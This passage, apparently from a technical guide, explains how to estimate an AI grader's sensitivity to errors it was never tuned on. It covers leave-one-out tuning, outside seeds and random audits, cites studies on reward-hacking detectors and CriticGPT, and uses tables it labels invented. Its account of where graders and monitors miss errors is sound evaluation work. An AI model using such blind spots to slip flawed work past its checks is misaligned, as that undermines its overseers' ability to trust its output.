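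Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a more varied test in *RH-Detect*. They trained a small Qwen model on five collections of examples to detect reward hacking and tested it on a sixth, holding out each collection in turn. Training improved the ranking score on five of the six collections, by between 0.005 and 0.239 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the other collection, the score fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The average rose by 0.036, so reporting only the average would have hidden this drop.

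The format of the examples mattered even more. After training on free-form answers, the model scored 0.997 on new free-form answers from the same collections, but its score on multiple-choice items fell from 0.587 to 0.445. The collections differ in format and labelling as well as in the kinds of cheating they contain, so none of these drops isolates the effect of a new kind of cheating.

The team should also hold out the parents and the requests, because the grader may otherwise do well by having learned their peculiarities. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) found that balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 0.19 higher on programs that had appeared in training than on new ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that nearly all the judges it tested did worse on new questions than on new answers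 to familiar questions.

Looking at the held-out failures also spoils them for later use. Wahi's system for tuning other agents' prompts reports only the overall pass rate from its held-out cases. On its largest suite, tuning raised that rate by 10.5 percentage points, close to the 11.1-point gain on the cases used for tuning, but with 19 held-out cases, a 10.5-point gain is a difference of two cases.

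### Leaving out one kind at a time

With only six kinds of error, setting several aside permanently would leave the team too few for tuning. It can instead tune six versions of the grader, each on five kinds, and test each version on the kind left out of its tuning. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Caught after tuning on all six kinds | Caught after tuning on the other five |
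|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 20 of 25 (80%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Boundary off by one | 20 of 25 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Reversed comparison | 23 of 25 (92%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Deleted check for unusual input | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong constant | 15 of 25 (60%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Library function that does not exist | 24 of 25 (96%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| **All** | **120 of 150 (80%)** | **96 of 150 (64%)** |

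Tuning on a kind is worth 16 points on average in this example, and 40 points for deleted checks. If the team treated the 96 catches as 150 independent results, it would report 64% with an interval of about 56% to 72%. That interval describes new seeds of the same six kinds. For kinds in general, the sample is the six percentages in the last column, which have a standard deviation *s* of about 20 points. With *k* kinds, the interval for the average is

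average ± *t* × *s* / √*k*,

where *t* is 2.57 for six kinds. This gives 64 ± 21, or 43% to 85%. The range for a single new kind is wider still:

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

That is 64% ± 56 percentage points, or 8% to 100%, since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The team would have learned almost nothing about how well its grader will detect the next new kind of error.

More seeds of each kind would barely help, because chance within the groups of 25 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Spreading the same 150 seeds over twelve kinds would help more, narrowing the interval for the average from ±21 points to about ±14 if the new kinds varied as much as the old ones.

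The six kinds are not a fair sample of the errors that will appear in the grader's real work, because the team picked them and all six are small slips, unlike a misread request. Even these wide intervals assume a fair sample. Each version also needs its own run on the clean parents to check for extra false alarms.

The table also measures the tuning method more than the finished grader. The team will tune the final version on all six kinds of error, which leaves no seeded kind to test it on.

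### Seeds from other people and other models

A separate team can write seeds that the grader's developers have never seen. The team should receive the requests, the clean parents and the rule for what counts as a defect, but not the list of six kinds, the grader's prompt or its past misses. Otherwise the team will probably write more defects of the same kinds.

If the frozen grader catches 80% of its developers' seeds and 60% of the outsiders', the outsiders' seeds may include kinds of error it handles badly, or they may be subtler. Sorting the seeds by kind and running an unrelated grader on both sets would help show which. The developers should read the misses from only part of the outsiders' set at a time.

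Published lists of failures can supply some of the same independence with less work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared its 13 families of planted faults with someone else's list of the ways AI agents fail, and 12 of the families corresponded to ten entries on the list. The comparison also showed that the test leaves out failures of long-term memory and of interaction with other agents. The code team could do a similar comparison in an afternoon.

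*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) checked its eight seeded kinds of error against natural errors. Three AI judges, without seeing the list of kinds, described whatever faults they found in 3,000 pieces of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. They produced 324 different labels, of which 313 fitted the eight kinds. The other 11 accounted for only 21 of the 41,365 reported errors.

That is nearly complete coverage of the errors these three judges can see. An error that all three overlook gets no label, so it can't lower the list's measured coverage. Broad kinds of error also make high coverage easy to achieve. A kind called "wrong logic" would cover most bugs in the code team's answers, but 25 seeds of it might all be reversed comparisons.

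Having another company's model write the seeds is cheaper than hiring people, but it may add fewer new kinds of error than hoped. *GRACE* (2026) sorted reasoning errors into eight categories using criticisms by a Qwen model, then had a Gemma model criticise the same steps. The same categories appeared in both models' criticisms, but at different frequencies. This is only indirect evidence about seeds, because the models were describing errors rather than writing them. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

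A second model is more useful for adding variety within a kind of error. If another model had written 50 different promises for the support desk, the result could not have depended on one sentence about a voucher.

### Errors that turn up later

Each newly discovered kind of natural error gives the team one chance to test the grader on a kind that nobody had seeded. The team should run the current grader on the new example and record the verdict before changing anything. Suppose the team discovers 12 new kinds in a year and the grader catches the first example of 5 of them. Its estimated sensitivity to unseeded kinds is then 42%, with an interval of about 15% to 72%.

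The estimate depends heavily on who discovered the new kinds of error. If the team blocks every answer that the grader flags, users see only answers it accepted, so any new kind they report is one the grader missed at least once. If the team finds new kinds by reading the grader's flags, the grader will have caught all of them. Only discoveries that don't depend on the grader's verdict are suitable for the estimate, such as errors found in a random sample of answers or in an earlier period when no grader was in use.

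After recording the verdict, the team should certify the example, collect or write more of the same kind, and add them to the test. Certification is needed because a wrong label can make a grader seem unable to detect a kind of error. Before *RTLReviewBench* checked its simulation tests, most of its AI reviewers appeared to miss 30–50% of the chip-design bugs from one source, but faulty tests accounted for much of this.

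Once the team starts seeding a kind of error, later scores on it no longer measure sensitivity to an unseeded kind. The collection will therefore cover more kinds of error over the years, but scores on it will never show how well the grader detects the kinds still missing.

### Auditing accepted work

All of these methods need somebody to think of an error or come across it first. A random audit of accepted work doesn't, because the sample contains whatever errors the grader let through, in their natural proportions.

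Suppose experts read a random 200 of the 830 answers that the team's grader accepted and find 10 flawed ones, and not the 19 of the earlier example. Then

missed = 830 × 10 / 200 = 41.5,

or about 42, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 75. With the 80 flawed answers that reviewers confirmed among the flags, the grader's sensitivity to natural errors is

80 / (80 + 41.5) = 0.66,

with a range of 0.52 to 0.80. Its sensitivity on the seeds was 0.80, right at the top of that range.

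As in the transfer test, the experts can sort the errors by kind to find out why. This split is invented too:

| | Confirmed among flagged answers | Found in the audit | Estimated missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six seeded kinds | 50 | 3 | 12.5 | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| All other kinds | 30 | 7 | 29 | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.72) |
| **Total** | **80** | **10** | **41.5** | **0.66 (0.52 to 0.80)** |

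The second row is the most direct estimate of sensitivity to unseeded kinds that the team can get, and it doesn't require listing those kinds in advance. In this example, the detection rate on seeds predicts the rate for the seeded kinds well but overstates it for the others. However, the two ranges overlap, and ten errors are too few to establish the difference. Four such weeks with the same rates would narrow the ranges to about 0.70 to 0.89 for the seeded kinds and 0.42 to 0.61 for the rest.

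The experts shouldn't know which answers the grader accepted, since they may read an accepted answer less carefully. Mixing in some answers the grader flagged would hide which ones it accepted. It would also make errors less rare, and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

An audit can't count errors that the experts also miss, so the estimated sensitivity of 0.66 is more likely to be too high than too low. If the experts notice only 70% of the flawed answers they read, the 10 they found imply about 14 in the sample and 59 among all the accepted answers, and the estimate drops to 0.57. Neither estimate would reflect a kind of error that looks right to both the experts and the grader.

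McAleese and colleagues provide some evidence on how much human readers miss. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, another person read its criticism and confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly bad rating.

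The two figures describe different answers, so they don't show that unaided readers miss three quarters of the errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged as suspicious. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, and the rest were sound, the overall rate would be 6% in both cases. Some people may also have agreed with a criticism that was wrong. Even so, the experiment shows that one person's approval is weak evidence that an answer is sound, and that criticism from a different grader can direct experts to answers worth checking again.

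The team can measure its experts' catch rate by mixing seeded answers into the ones they review, preferably seeded answers that the grader accepted. If the experts catch 14 of 20, that result supports the 70% guessed in the calculation above, although it too comes from planted errors.

The audit can also miss rare errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains code that deletes a user's files, and the grader always accepts it. About one of each week's 830 answers will contain such code, and a sample of 200 has a 24% chance of including it. The team would need 11 weekly audits for a 95% chance of seeing even one. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, it would take about two years.

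The team can't assume that the grader treats rare errors like common ones either. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judges' error counts with experts' counts. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.87–0.91 for false findings and 0.74–0.75 for missing ones, but only 0.26–0.47 for four rarer kinds of error. Some of that drop may be noise, because there were few examples of each rarer kind. If an error is both rare and dangerous, the team would do better to seed it than to wait for an audit to find one.
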